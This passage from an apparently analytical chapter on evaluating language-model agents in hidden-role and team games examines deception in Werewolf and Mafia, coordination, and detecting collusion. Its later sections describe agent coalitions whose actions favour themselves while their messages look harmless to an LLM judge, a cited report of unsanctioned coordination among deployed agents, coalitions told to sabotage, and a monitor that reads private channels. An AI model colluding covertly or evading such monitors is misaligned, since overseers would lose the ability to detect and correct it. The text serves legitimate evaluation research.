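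The village can reject accurate information even when a player shares it early. In one of Foaster's games, the seer correctly announced on the first day that the new mayor was a werewolf. The mayor, played by Grok 4 Fast, called this a rushed accusation that would divide the village, and the village executed the seer.

Whatever the model, the mafiosi almost always answered the detective's accusation by accusing the detective. They differed more in how well they carried out this strategy than in the strategy itself. Speaking last raised the mafioso's win rate from 35 to 41 percent and the detective's from 65 to 72 percent. Players called Bob also won about 2 percentage points more often than players called Diana. An evaluator should therefore randomize both speaking order and names.

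The rankings also depend on the prompt. Costa and Vicente repeated the deception test with a prompt of about a dozen words instead of 800. The new scores correlated with the original ones at only 0.5 ± 0.2, although they describe the rankings as "highly consistent" in a figure caption.

In Mini-Mafia, the roles determine who is lying, because the mafioso lies about being innocent and the detective is right about who the mafioso is. WOLF, by Agarwal and colleagues, instead measures detection one statement at a time. Each speaker labels their own statement as honest or deceptive, and the other players try to guess the label. The results therefore depend on what the models count as deception. Villagers in WOLF labeled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, often for being cautious or leaving something out. In Triadic Werewolf, which asks speakers for the same kind of label, villagers labeled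 at most 7 percent of their statements deceptive.

The WOLF figures are also inconsistent. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31 percent of werewolf turns. The results section reports 324 statements. Werewolves made 74 of these and labeled 56 of their own (76 percent) deceptive. The section also reports an average of 32.4 statements per game, which would total 3,240 over 100 games. The reported overall accuracy of the guesses is 52 percent, but the counts printed beside it give 57 percent. These numbers are too unreliable to support a conclusion about how well models detect lies.

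### Swapping models between the sides

Once the evaluator has allowed for the rules, swapping models can show whether a minority wins because it deceives well or because the majority reasons badly. In Mini-Mafia, the mafioso wins 54 percent of games when Mistral 7B plays every role and 8 percent when Grok 3 Mini does. When both models face the same towns, Mistral no longer looks like a far better liar. The table gives the mafioso's wins in 100 games.

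| Mafioso | Mistral 7B plays the town | Grok 3 Mini plays the town |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 59 | 8 |

As the mafioso, Grok won slightly more often than Mistral against both towns, but the difference was 5 or 6 games, too small to show which is the better liar. Changing the town changed the result by about 50 games, so Mistral's high win rate against itself was due to a weak town.

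This was an extreme pair, but the same pattern holds across all ten models. The mafioso's average win rate ranged from 9 percent against the best of the five towns to 49 percent against the worst. Averaged over those towns, the best mafioso won 40 percent and the worst 20 percent. Some models deceive better than others, but the choice of town mattered about twice as much. This comparison slightly favors the towns, because changing the town replaces two players and changing the mafioso replaces one.

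With Mistral in all three roles, the town won 46 games in 100. It won 54 when Grok replaced Mistral as the detective, 70 when Grok replaced it as the villager, and 98 when Grok took both roles. Together the two changes added 52 wins, compared with 8 and 24 separately. The formula predicts an effect like this because v multiplies the difference between m and d, so a villager who listens well gains most from a detective who speaks clearly.

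In a larger game, the evaluator should have every model play the werewolves against every model playing the village. Foaster's round-robin does this, but it has ten matches per pair, so each model probably plays each side only five times against a given opponent. Five matches are too few to judge a single pair, so the overall ratings are more informative than any one pair's results.

Foaster's transcripts also suggest that the same style of deception can work on one village and fail on another. In one match, the seer, played by GPT-OSS, correctly exposed a werewolf played by Grok 4. The werewolf claimed to be the real seer, its partner backed the claim, and the last villager helped them vote out the seer. In another match, villagers played by Qwen3 noticed that the two Grok 4 werewolves always defended each other. The villagers executed one, and the witch poisoned the other the next night.

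Another useful control is to replace the werewolves with a script that repeats a few harmless phrases. If the villagers still do no better than random elimination, clever lying can't explain their failure.

### Do villagers follow the accuser or the accusation?

Win rates can show that a village reasons badly but not where its reasoning goes wrong. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a villager responds when one player accuses another, which is one step in that reasoning.

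The researchers collected 1,224 messages expressing suspicion or making an accusation from 200 seven-player games between language models. For each message, they gave a model everything one surviving villager had seen up to that point. The model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strong belief that the player was on the village's side) to +3 (strong belief that the player was a werewolf). It then read the message and reported, on a similar scale, how much its suspicion of each had changed. Every model read the same messages, so differences between models could not come from playing different games.

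Before reading the accusation, every group of models suspected the real werewolves more than the villagers. The gap was 0.80 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 points for those above 10 billion. In a smaller test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap was 2.01 points.

The table shows how much the messages raised suspicion of the accused, depending on whether the model already trusted the accuser and which side the accuser was really on.

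| Models | Trusted villager | Trusted werewolf | Distrusted villager | Distrusted werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 open-weight configurations | +0.94 | +0.96 | +0.33 | +0.14 |
| 6 closed models | +0.63 | +0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

The open-weight models' suspicion of an accused player rose most when they trusted the accuser, but on average it rose a little even when they distrusted the accuser. The closed models' reactions depended much more on who made the accusation. When they distrusted the accuser, they became less suspicious of the accused, which makes sense if werewolves usually accuse villagers.

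Yang and colleagues seem too harsh in treating the readiness to follow a trusted werewolf as a failure to consider that the accuser might be deceptive. A model that trusts two accusers equally has no reason to respond differently to the one who is secretly a werewolf, unless the message reveals it. The earlier mistake was trusting the werewolf, which the closed models did less often, or at least with less harm. Across all direct accusations in the closed models' games, accusations by villagers raised suspicion of the accused by 0.52, while those by werewolves lowered it by 0.13. For the open-weight models, both raised it, by 0.98 and 0.74.

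An accusation from a player whose role is unknown should count for little. Suppose a villager faces five other players, two of whom are werewolves, so each has a 40 percent chance of being a werewolf. One of the five then accuses another. If the accuser is a werewolf, the accused is innocent, assuming that werewolves don't accuse each other. The accuser has a 60 percent chance of being a villager, so if a villager's accusation is right with probability q, the accused is a werewolf with probability 0.6q. This exceeds the original 40 percent only if q is above 2/3, but a villager accusing one of the other four at random would be right half the time. Unless villagers are good at spotting werewolves, an accusation should make its target look slightly more innocent.

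The open-weight models also became less suspicious of the accuser, by about half a point after a direct accusation from a villager and a third of a point after one from a werewolf. This is a more serious weakness, because a werewolf loses very little by accusing someone. It could gain trust with one accusation and use that trust to make the next one more effective.

The study measures what models report believing, not how they vote. Yang and colleagues also showed each model its earlier rating when asking how that rating had changed, so that the model would respond to the new message instead of reassessing the whole game. Seeing the earlier rating may have anchored the model's answer.

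### Do the werewolves coordinate?

An obvious measure of coordination is how often the werewolves vote for the same player. Mittal reports it for each day of play.

| Model | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 75% | 83% | 100% |

Mittal writes that agreement rises steadily in every model and concludes that the werewolves use the public debate to coordinate. But GPT-4.1's agreement drops from 80 to 75 percent before reaching 100. Its later figures are also weak evidence, because at least 13 of its 20 games ended with the first day's vote, leaving no more than seven for the second day. If the count includes days when only one werewolf is alive, agreement would tend to rise anyway, because it is automatic on those days and they become more common as the game goes on.

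Werewolves may also vote alike because everyone does. On the first day of the DeepSeek games, the most popular target received 82 percent of the votes on average. If any two players voted independently at that rate, both would choose this target about 67 percent of the time (0.82²). The DeepSeek werewolves agreed only 60 percent of the time. The GPT-4.1 werewolves agreed 80 percent of the time, compared with an expected 67 percent, and the Llama werewolves agreed 65 percent of the time, compared with an expected 59 percent. First-day agreement is therefore weak evidence of coordination. On the second day, the expected rate was 58 or 59 percent for all three models, but the werewolves agreed 75 to 88 percent of the time, so some of them may have been coordinating by then.

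Werewolves can vote alike and still play badly. GPT-4.1's werewolves agreed more than the others on the first day, but about 60 percent of their votes went to the Jester, the player they most needed to keep in the game. The Grok 4 werewolves in Foaster's matches supported each other so consistently that an attentive village caught them both.

Counting matching votes can also make good coordination look like a breakdown. Foaster describes a version of Kimi K2 that, as a werewolf, often joined or even led the attack on its own partner when the village was about to convict the partner anyway. This made the surviving werewolf look trustworthy, so it may have been the best move for the team.

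An evaluator should therefore count only days when both werewolves are alive, and compare how often they vote together with how often pairs of villagers do on the same days. The count should also separate votes that helped the werewolves from votes that hurt them. If the werewolves have a private night chat, the evaluator can check whether they did by day what they agreed at night, and so count a planned betrayal as coordination.

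## Varying team size, communication links and membership

To test whether a private night chat helps the werewolves, an evaluator can run the same games with the chat switched off. The same method works for a team's size, who may message whom, whether one member leads, and whether the members share a model. But changing one of these often changes something else. A larger team usually gets more computation and sometimes more facts, and a team with fewer links may also end up with a leader.

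### Star, tree, chain and graph

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, compare four arrangements:

- In a *star*, a central planner gives all the other agents their tasks and collects the results.
- In a *tree*, a top planner delegates to lower planners, who direct the remaining agents.
- In a *chain*, agents act in sequence and each passes its decision to the next.
- In a *graph*, agents message each other directly and plan at the same time.

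Agents share a goal in four of the benchmark's six tasks: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults and programming. The other two are bargaining and Werewolf. Zhu and colleagues compared the arrangements only on the research task, in which agents with different specialties write a proposal together and a language model grades it. The graph did best overall. Its task score was close to the star's, but its agents planned more efficiently and used the fewest tokens. The tree had the lowest task and coordination scores and used many tokens.

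This result may not hold for a team with an opponent, and Zhu and colleagues used only the graph for Werewolf and bargaining. In a Werewolf village, a graph would let a werewolf lobby each villager separately. A star would prevent that, but a werewolf at the center would control everything the villagers heard. New links can also change the best result a team can guarantee. In the five-player matching game with one hidden opponent, private messages raise the team's value from 1/16 to 1/6, so a higher win rate with private links doesn't by itself show that the team played better.

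Unlike the graph, the star also has a planner that assigns the work. An evaluator can test leadership alone by keeping every link and appointing one member to make the final decision. To test the links alone, the evaluator should have the same member decide under both arrangements.

The prompt's description of the communication links can matter more than the links themselves. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four different models play a Stag Hunt. Each player sends one word and then chooses stag or hare. Stag gives each player 10 points if all four choose it, but nothing if anyone chooses hare. Hare always gives 3 points. In broadcast, everyone sees every word. In the ring, players see only their two neighbors' words. In the star, the central player sees every word and the others see only the central player's. The table shows how often all four chose stag, over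 20 five-round games per condition.

| Prompt | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes who sees what | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Does not describe it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses because agents reason about messages they can't see, and that losing the messages does little harm. The ring results support the second claim, since the same messages were missing in both rows. The first claim is less certain, because the second prompt also left out the number of players. An agent that doesn't know about a fourth player has no reason to worry about that player's intentions. No messages are hidden in the broadcast arrangement, yet cooperation still differed by 30 points between the prompts. Stating the number of players in both prompts would show how much of the difference comes from leaving it out.

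Agents may also ignore the links they have. *ForestBench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns the log of a team's work into a diagram with an arrow for each transfer of information from one action to a later one. It tested six ready-made team designs on reasoning, programming and search tasks. Accuracy was similar, between 53 and 57 percent, although the diagrams differed considerably. The later text resembled the earlier text in only 21 to 32 percent of transfers. This is a rough measure, because an agent can use a message without repeating its wording. But if removing a link makes no difference, the evaluator should check whether the agents were using it.

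### Adding members

Zhu and colleagues also ran the research task with one, three, five and seven agents. The task score rose gradually, the coordination score rose sharply between one and three agents, and a measure of progress fell. Some of this follows from how they calculate the scores. The progress measure is

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where N is the number of agents, M is the number of milestones in the task and nⱼ is the number of milestones to which agent j contributed. If two agents contribute to every milestone, a team of three scores 2/3 and a team of seven scores 2/7, even though both finish the task. The coordination score is the average of a planning grade and a communication grade, and the communication grade is zero when nobody communicates. A single agent presumably loses half the available marks this way. Only the task score says much about whether the extra agents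 helped.

Win rates in hidden-role games can also change with team size when coordination has not improved. By Migdał's formula, adding two villagers to a game with five villagers and two werewolves raises the village's chance of winning under random elimination from 23 to 30 percent.

A larger team also gets more attempts at a problem. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) controls for this by comparing a team of communicating agents against the best of the same number of agents working alone. The test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, three communicating agents succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 25.9 percent for the best of three separate agents, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. Extra computation was still necessary. When five communicating agents each had only a fifth of the usual budget,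 the team did worse than a single agent with the full budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly reports that under a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning gets sharply worse once a team has more than three or four members.

### Copies of one model without messages

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, published in August 2026, tests what copies of a model can do without communication links. Each agent knows that the others run the same model, and each game lasts one round. The two-player part has seven scored games with two to ten actions per player. Players do best by making the same choice in some games, such as the Stag Hunt, but have to choose differently in an anti-coordination game.

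A score of 0 means the players' joint payoff equals that of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 means the best possible joint payoff and −1 means the worst. In one example, the players get 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each averages 1.2 points, or 2.4 together. This baseline is low because the players fail to match 52 percent of the time. Two copies that both choose A get 5 points together and score 1. Both choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium, so "beating Nash" here means doing better than the randomizing equilibrium, not every equilibrium.

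Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the maximum score in five of the seven games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters mostly scored above 0, but several did very badly when teammates had to make different choices. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored below −0.5 in the anti-coordination game. Copies that reason alike tend to choose alike, which hurts the team when its members need to take different roles.

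The team games had two teams of two or three agents each. Only the open-weight models played them, because running the two stronger models would have cost too much. With two actions, every model beat the baseline in a threshold game, which rewards both teams only if each has enough members choosing the required action. Scores in that game ranged from 0.06 to 0.59. Eight of the eleven models fell below the baseline in three of the other five games. With three actions, nearly all scores were negative, and the highest was 0.24, in the threshold game. Gemma 4 E4B's score in the coordination game fell from 0.13 with two actions to −0.12 with three. Scores in the two-player games stayed fairly stable from two actions to ten.

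These results don't isolate the effect of team size, because the team games also have different payoffs and a second team. The score is based on both teams' combined payoff, so it doesn't show whether a team would beat its opponent. A cleaner test would give two, three and four copies the same game with the same payoff rule.

Mixing models changes how well members predict each other, as with unfamiliar partners in word games, and what each member tends to do. When El Mir and colleagues described the ring to the players, Llama chose stag 67 percent of the time and Qwen 59 percent, but Mixtral and DeepSeek chose it less than 10 percent of the time. The team needed all four to choose stag, so the two least cooperative models largely determined the result. To tell whether mixing itself hurts a team, an evaluator also needs to test each model in a team of its own copies.

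### Rivalry between teams

The presence of another team may also change how members treat each other. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games among six copies of one model. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other nothing. The prompts called the choices "action a" and "action b", and hid the opponent's identity and group in the first round of a match.

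The tournaments had three versions. In the first, everyone played everyone for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest group score, and players met only members of the other team. In the third, the same teams competed, but everyone played everyone and aimed for both a high group score and a high personal score. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often players cooperated.

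| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third version, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Their first-round cooperation rates were also highest there, at 39 and 43 percent, compared with at most 29 percent in the other versions. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game poorly.

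It isn't clear that rivalry caused the increase, because the goal changed too and there was no control with a group goal but no rival group. Two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both do. An agent trying to raise its group's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if there is no other group. The first-round result has a similar explanation, since two of the five players an agent meets are teammates in the third version and none are in the second.

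### Inferring teammates' traits

Team members might coordinate better if they kept track of how capable and trustworthy the others are. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents rate each partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as reliability, honesty and willingness to share information. The ratings and brief evidence for each went into the prompt for the agent's next decision.

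In a 50-round Stag Hunt against scripted partners, these profiles reduced Qwen3-8B's shortfall from the best possible payoff from 65 to 15 percent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shortfall fell from 135 to 78 percent. Each script had a fixed probability of cooperating and of carrying out its choice, which suits a method that looks for stable traits.

The researchers then used four MultiAgentBench tasks, including Werewolf. The table shows Werewolf task scores, averaged over 100 games.

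| Players | No profiles | Profiles by GPT-4o-mini | Profiles by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Only the gains from Qwen's profiles were statistically significant. Qwen used more of the rating scale, while GPT-4o-mini described nearly everyone favorably. Villagers' trustworthiness ratings averaged 0.75 points higher than werewolves', and players rated high in malice were more likely to be voted out.

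Inferring traits therefore seems to help when the profiles distinguish between players. It also uses more tokens, roughly doubling the total in the tasks with the most communication, and no control group used the same number of tokens for something else. GPT-4o-mini's profiles are a partial control, because they also added notes about the other players but helped less.

### Holding computation and the opponent constant

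*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) gives a practical method for limiting a team's computation. Yang and Shi compared a single customer-service agent with a team of three: one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on policy. Everything the team wrote, including hidden reasoning, counted toward a shared limit based on the single agent's token use. The limit excluded what the agents read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on both would mostly have counted the team's repeated reading of the same prompts.

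The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Yang and Shi also removed the limit in the two comparisons where an earlier rule of thumb predicted that a team would help. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent and wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. These results are weak evidence against teams in general because this team had a serious flaw. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written.

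When a different language model played the customer, the tie became a 10-point advantage for the team. An opponent could affect a comparison just as much, so it should also stay the same.

An earlier benchmark, *BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), shows how easily an opponent can change by accident. It uses a tank game with seven stages. The first two test a single agent's navigation, and later stages add a teammate, an opponent, opposing teams and temporary alliances. The model Yi-1.5-9B always controls the other side.

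Wang and colleagues repeated the last three stages without messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 7.2 to 4.9, but eight of the eleven models scored higher. They conclude that communication helped only Claude and GPT-4o-mini, but Llama 3 8B's score fell by 0.3, the same as GPT-4o-mini's. With three to five runs per stage, such small differences mean little. The opponents also lost their messages, so a model might have scored higher because its own messages had been harmful or because the opponents played worse without theirs. To separate these explanations, the evaluator should silence only the team under test.

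### A test with eight conditions

Suppose two teams race to find a hiding place. Twelve clues together identify it, and each team has a full set divided among its members. The first team to name the place wins, and a wrong answer loses. The opponent is always three copies of the same model with the same prompt, links and budget. The evaluator varies three features of the other team:

- **Size.** The team has three members with four clues each, or six members with two each. A team of two would be too small, because a star and a graph would then both consist of the same single link.
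- **Links.** In the star, members can exchange messages only with a captain. In the graph, anyone can message anyone. The captain gives the team's answer in both, so leadership stays the same.
- **Models.** The mixed team contains equal numbers of models A, B and C, which take turns as captain. The same-model condition divides its games equally among teams of only A, only B and only C. Both conditions therefore use each model equally often.

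Every team may write 24,000 tokens per game, drawn from a shared account. The evaluator records reading separately, because in a graph of six, five other members may read every message. Each of the eight conditions plays the same 120 puzzles, for 960 games in total. These win rates are invented:

| Members | Links | Same model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | star | 48% | 50% |
| 3 | graph | 56% | 58% |
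| 6 | star | 54% | 46% |
| 6 | graph | 44% | 36% |

The effect of the communication links depends on team size. The graph's win rate is 8 percentage points higher than the star's with three members and 10 points lower with six. These differences nearly cancel when averaged over everything else, leaving the star at 49.5 percent and the graph at 48.5 percent. An evaluator who had tested only one size would have drawn a general conclusion that is wrong for the other.

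Teams of one model win 3 percentage points more often than mixed teams. With 480 games on each side, the standard error of this difference is about 3.2 points, so it could easily be chance. The difference changes by 18 points between the two team sizes, with a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance is a less likely explanation for that change. These standard errors assume the games are independent. Comparing results puzzle by puzzle should reduce the error, since some puzzles are harder for every team.

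Several mistakes could make the larger team look better organized than it is. Giving each of its six members 8,000 tokens, as in the team of three, would double the total to 48,000. Adding twelve new clues to keep four per member would give the team more information. Letting every member submit an answer would give it six attempts instead of three. Fixing the total budget tests whether dividing the same resources among more agents helps, but it leaves each member of the larger team with fewer tokens for reasoning. An evaluator who wants to know whether adding three agents helps should instead keep the budget per member constant and report the larger total alongside any gain.

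## Detecting collusion and telling it from permitted teamwork

A team that does better with a private channel has probably used it for teamwork. If two members of a larger group use the same kind of channel for their own gain, their messages may look much the same. An evaluator has to know what the rules allow to tell teamwork from collusion, and contract bridge has an unusually clear rule about this.

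In bridge, two pairs of partners compete, and before playing their cards they bid for the right to choose the trump suit. A bid is a promise to win a certain number of tricks, but it also gives the bidder's partner information about the bidder's hand. Partners may agree beforehand on what their bids mean. Many pairs agree, for example, that an opening bid of two hearts shows a weak hand with six hearts. Partners must disclose these agreements to their opponents, who may ask what a bid means. A pair that keeps a meaning secret, or signals by hesitating or changing tone of voice, is cheating.

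Other games have different rules about what partners may keep secret. In Decrypto, Alice and Bob get secret keywords and are meant to exploit what Eve doesn't know. An evaluator who wants a disclosure rule like the one in bridge can have each team write down its conventions before play and show them to the opponent. To check for undisclosed signals, the evaluator can give another copy of the partner's model the partner's cards, the bids and the disclosed conventions. If the real partner consistently guesses the bidder's hand better than this copy does, the pair may be using a signal it has not disclosed.

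### A definition and three cases

Let π be how all the agents play when they follow the rules without coordinating, and π′ how they play when some of them coordinate. U_k is agent k's expected payoff. A coalition C of at least two agents colludes against a group of outsiders V if

U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every member j of C,

U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every outsider i in V,

and the coordination breaks a rule or works against the objective that the evaluator gave the agents.

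The two inequalities come from a 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies that definition to language models under the name *weak collusion*. The inequalities can hold without any intention to collude. On their own they are too broad, because they also describe most successful teams in a competitive game. The condition about rules and objectives excludes permitted teamwork.

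In the game Werewolf, werewolves who agree on a victim at night probably win more often than werewolves who choose separately, and the villagers win less often. This is not collusion, because the rules tell the werewolves to confer. Two poker players who follow a joint strategy against a third also gain at their opponent's expense, but they are colluding because poker forbids joint strategies.

A temporary alliance is also legitimate when the rules allow it. For example, two players in a war game may agree to attack the leader, and both may gain at the leader's expense. The same agreement would be collusion if the rules required every player to act alone.

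Suppose two suppliers must bid independently for a series of contracts. Each contract costs either supplier 40 to fulfill, the buyer will pay up to 100, and the lower bid wins. Competition should push the price down toward 40. Instead, the suppliers agree to take turns winning at 90. Each then earns an average of 25 per contract, and the buyer pays about 50 more than under competition. This is collusion because the agreement breaks the rule on independent bids and benefits the suppliers at the buyer's expense.

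### Alliances that the rules allow

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a game around temporary alliances. Four players fight over 12 territories in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins alone. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player may start a private conversation with one opponent. Players can share information, place troops on each other's territory or promise not to attack, but promises aren't binding.

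Language-model agents won this game 22.2 percent of the time when they could negotiate, but only 12.3 percent when the researchers barred them from negotiating. The other three players could still negotiate with each other, so the drop may come partly from facing alliances and partly from being unable to form them.

The researchers also had 40 people play 82 games, each against three language models. The table compares the people with models playing from the same starting positions.

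| | Humans | Average of assigned models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The introduction to *Cooperate to Compete* gives the humans' deal rate as 73.5 percent, not 83.5. The paper's abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the difference in kept agreements is statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conference abstract limits the claim to the best human players and the best model.

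Breaking promises is not collusion here either, because the rules allow lying. When the researchers prompted agents to deceive where necessary, the share of negotiations containing a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 percent, and the win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent.

The conversation tool is named "Collude" in the prompts, and the game history records that one player "colluded" with another whenever they talk. A monitor that searched the logs for this word would flag every negotiation. A better sign of a hidden team would be a player who keeps sending troops to another after doing so no longer improves the sender's own chances of winning. Since only one player can win, an ordinary ally should eventually stop helping.

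### Measuring the harm as regret

Collusion can also happen inside a team whose members all have the same objective. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in three simulated workplaces. In one, agents divide up software tickets; in another, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent distributes supplies; and in the third, agents schedule meetings. For an example outside simulations, the paper cites an August 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI agents.

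The ticket environment shows how the method works:

1. The researchers define a joint score for the whole team. Each agent may take one ticket. The score rises with the number of tickets taken and their priority, and falls with the cost of the work and with every duplicate claim.
2. Each agent knows its own skills and available hours, which determine what each ticket would cost it.
3. The agents discuss their plans on a public channel for several rounds, and then each commits to a ticket or skips.
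4. In some runs, the researchers open a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. Nothing in the prompt suggests that they should collude.
5. In other runs, the researchers also tell the two that they are a secret coalition and should maximize their own combined reward.
6. The researchers compare the results with those of a control group that has only the public channel.

The harm to the whole team is its regret, which is the best achievable joint score minus the score it obtained:

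regret = F(x*) − F(x)

where x is the set of choices the agents made, x* is the best possible set and F is the joint score. Each agent acts only once, so a computer can often find x* by trying every combination. In a longer task, it would be harder to tell whether a poor result came from the coalition or from an unlucky earlier decision.

Suppose the best possible score is 100, ordinary agents reach 90, and a team containing a coalition reaches 88. That team has 12 points of regret, but only 2 can be attributed to the coalition, because ordinary agents already lose 10 by planning badly or misunderstanding each other. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition *Δ-collusive* if the result falls at least Δ short of the optimum, x*. Taken literally, this definition would make any two of the ordinary agents 10-collusive. The researchers therefore say that x* should in practice be the result of the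 same agents playing without collusion, which gives the correct figure of 2.

Even those 2 points could be due to chance. If the difference between matched games with and without the coalition has a standard deviation of 8 points, 40 pairs of games give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero. With 100 pairs, the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 3.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

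A small drop in the total can also hide a larger transfer between agents. Suppose four ordinary agents earn 22.5 points each, for a total of 90. With the coalition, its two members earn 25 each and the other two earn 19 each, for a total of 88. The total falls by only 2 points, but the members gain 5 between them and the others lose 7. An evaluator should therefore compare what members and outsiders earn separately, as well as the total.

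Nakamura and colleagues measure what they call *coalition advantage*. For each agent, they calculate its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. They then subtract the members' average regret from the outsiders' average. A positive result means the members chose better for themselves than the outsiders did. The measure may miss some harm. If the coalition has taken the best tickets and duplicate claims are costly, an outsider left with a poor ticket has nothing better to switch to, so its regret is zero even though the coalition caused its loss. Comparing each agent's earnings with those in the control group would reveal this loss.

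### Messages and actions can disagree

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of 19 models scored higher than their own control group.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and told to favor the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase in coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score higher by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

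Nakamura and colleagues take the first column as evidence of hidden collusion, where the actions favor the coalition but the messages look harmless. But if the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some increase by chance, and 11 of 19 is close to half. The rows also have different thresholds, since any increase counts for actions but only a full point counts for messages.

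The paper's own statistical tests suggest the opposite. Averaged over all 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected actions.

GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest case of a model whose actions favored a coalition while the judge detected little. Over 50 versions of the task, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30) but the judge's score by only 0.13. The researchers chose to test this model further because its first ten versions had shown a large effect, and they seem to have included those ten in the 50. A fairer test would use only new versions. A higher coalition advantage also doesn't show that the whole team did worse.

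The rise in the judge's score may not reflect collusion either. In the paper's example of "unprompted" collusion, one agent privately tells another which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. One of the three rating scales also counts secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a private channel could raise the score whatever the agents use it for. The paper acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate. An evaluator could separate them by giving another control group an extra channel that everyone can read.

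Coalitions of Kimi K2 agents discussed collusion in the ticket environment but gained no significant advantage, even when they chose first. A judge relying on their messages would overestimate the harm.

The opposite happened in the hospital environment, where the researchers told some coalitions to enrich themselves without lowering the joint score. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the team's regret stayed at the level of ordinary play. An evaluator who watched only the joint score would have missed this advantage. Departments without the supply agent's help did worse because they had fewer actions available. The researchers told other coalitions to do as much damage as possible, even to themselves. With the supply agent, these coalitions raised regret from below 0.1 to between 0.16 and 0.30, on a scale where the worst possible result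 is 1. A coalition whose members also lose is sabotaging the team but doesn't meet the definition of collusion.

Coalitions can also try to influence outsiders. In the ticket environment, some offered misleading advice, claimed authority or traded favors. The paper describes misleading advice as the most consistently effective tactic, but in its detailed results, misleading advice lowered the coalition's average regret in only five of nine combinations of model and communication network. Claiming authority also did so in five, and trading favors in three. With five runs per combination, these counts don't establish that any one tactic is best.

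In one experiment, a monitor read the private channel between pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents that had been told to form a coalition, and posted any coalition planning it found on the public channel. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 matched pairs of runs. The monitor's instructions are broad enough that it could flag a harmless agreement to avoid duplicate work, but a false alarm does little damage because the monitor only publishes what it finds. Like the disclosure rule in bridge, this lets partners coordinate as long as everyone else can find out what they have agreed.

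### Offering agents a secret advantage

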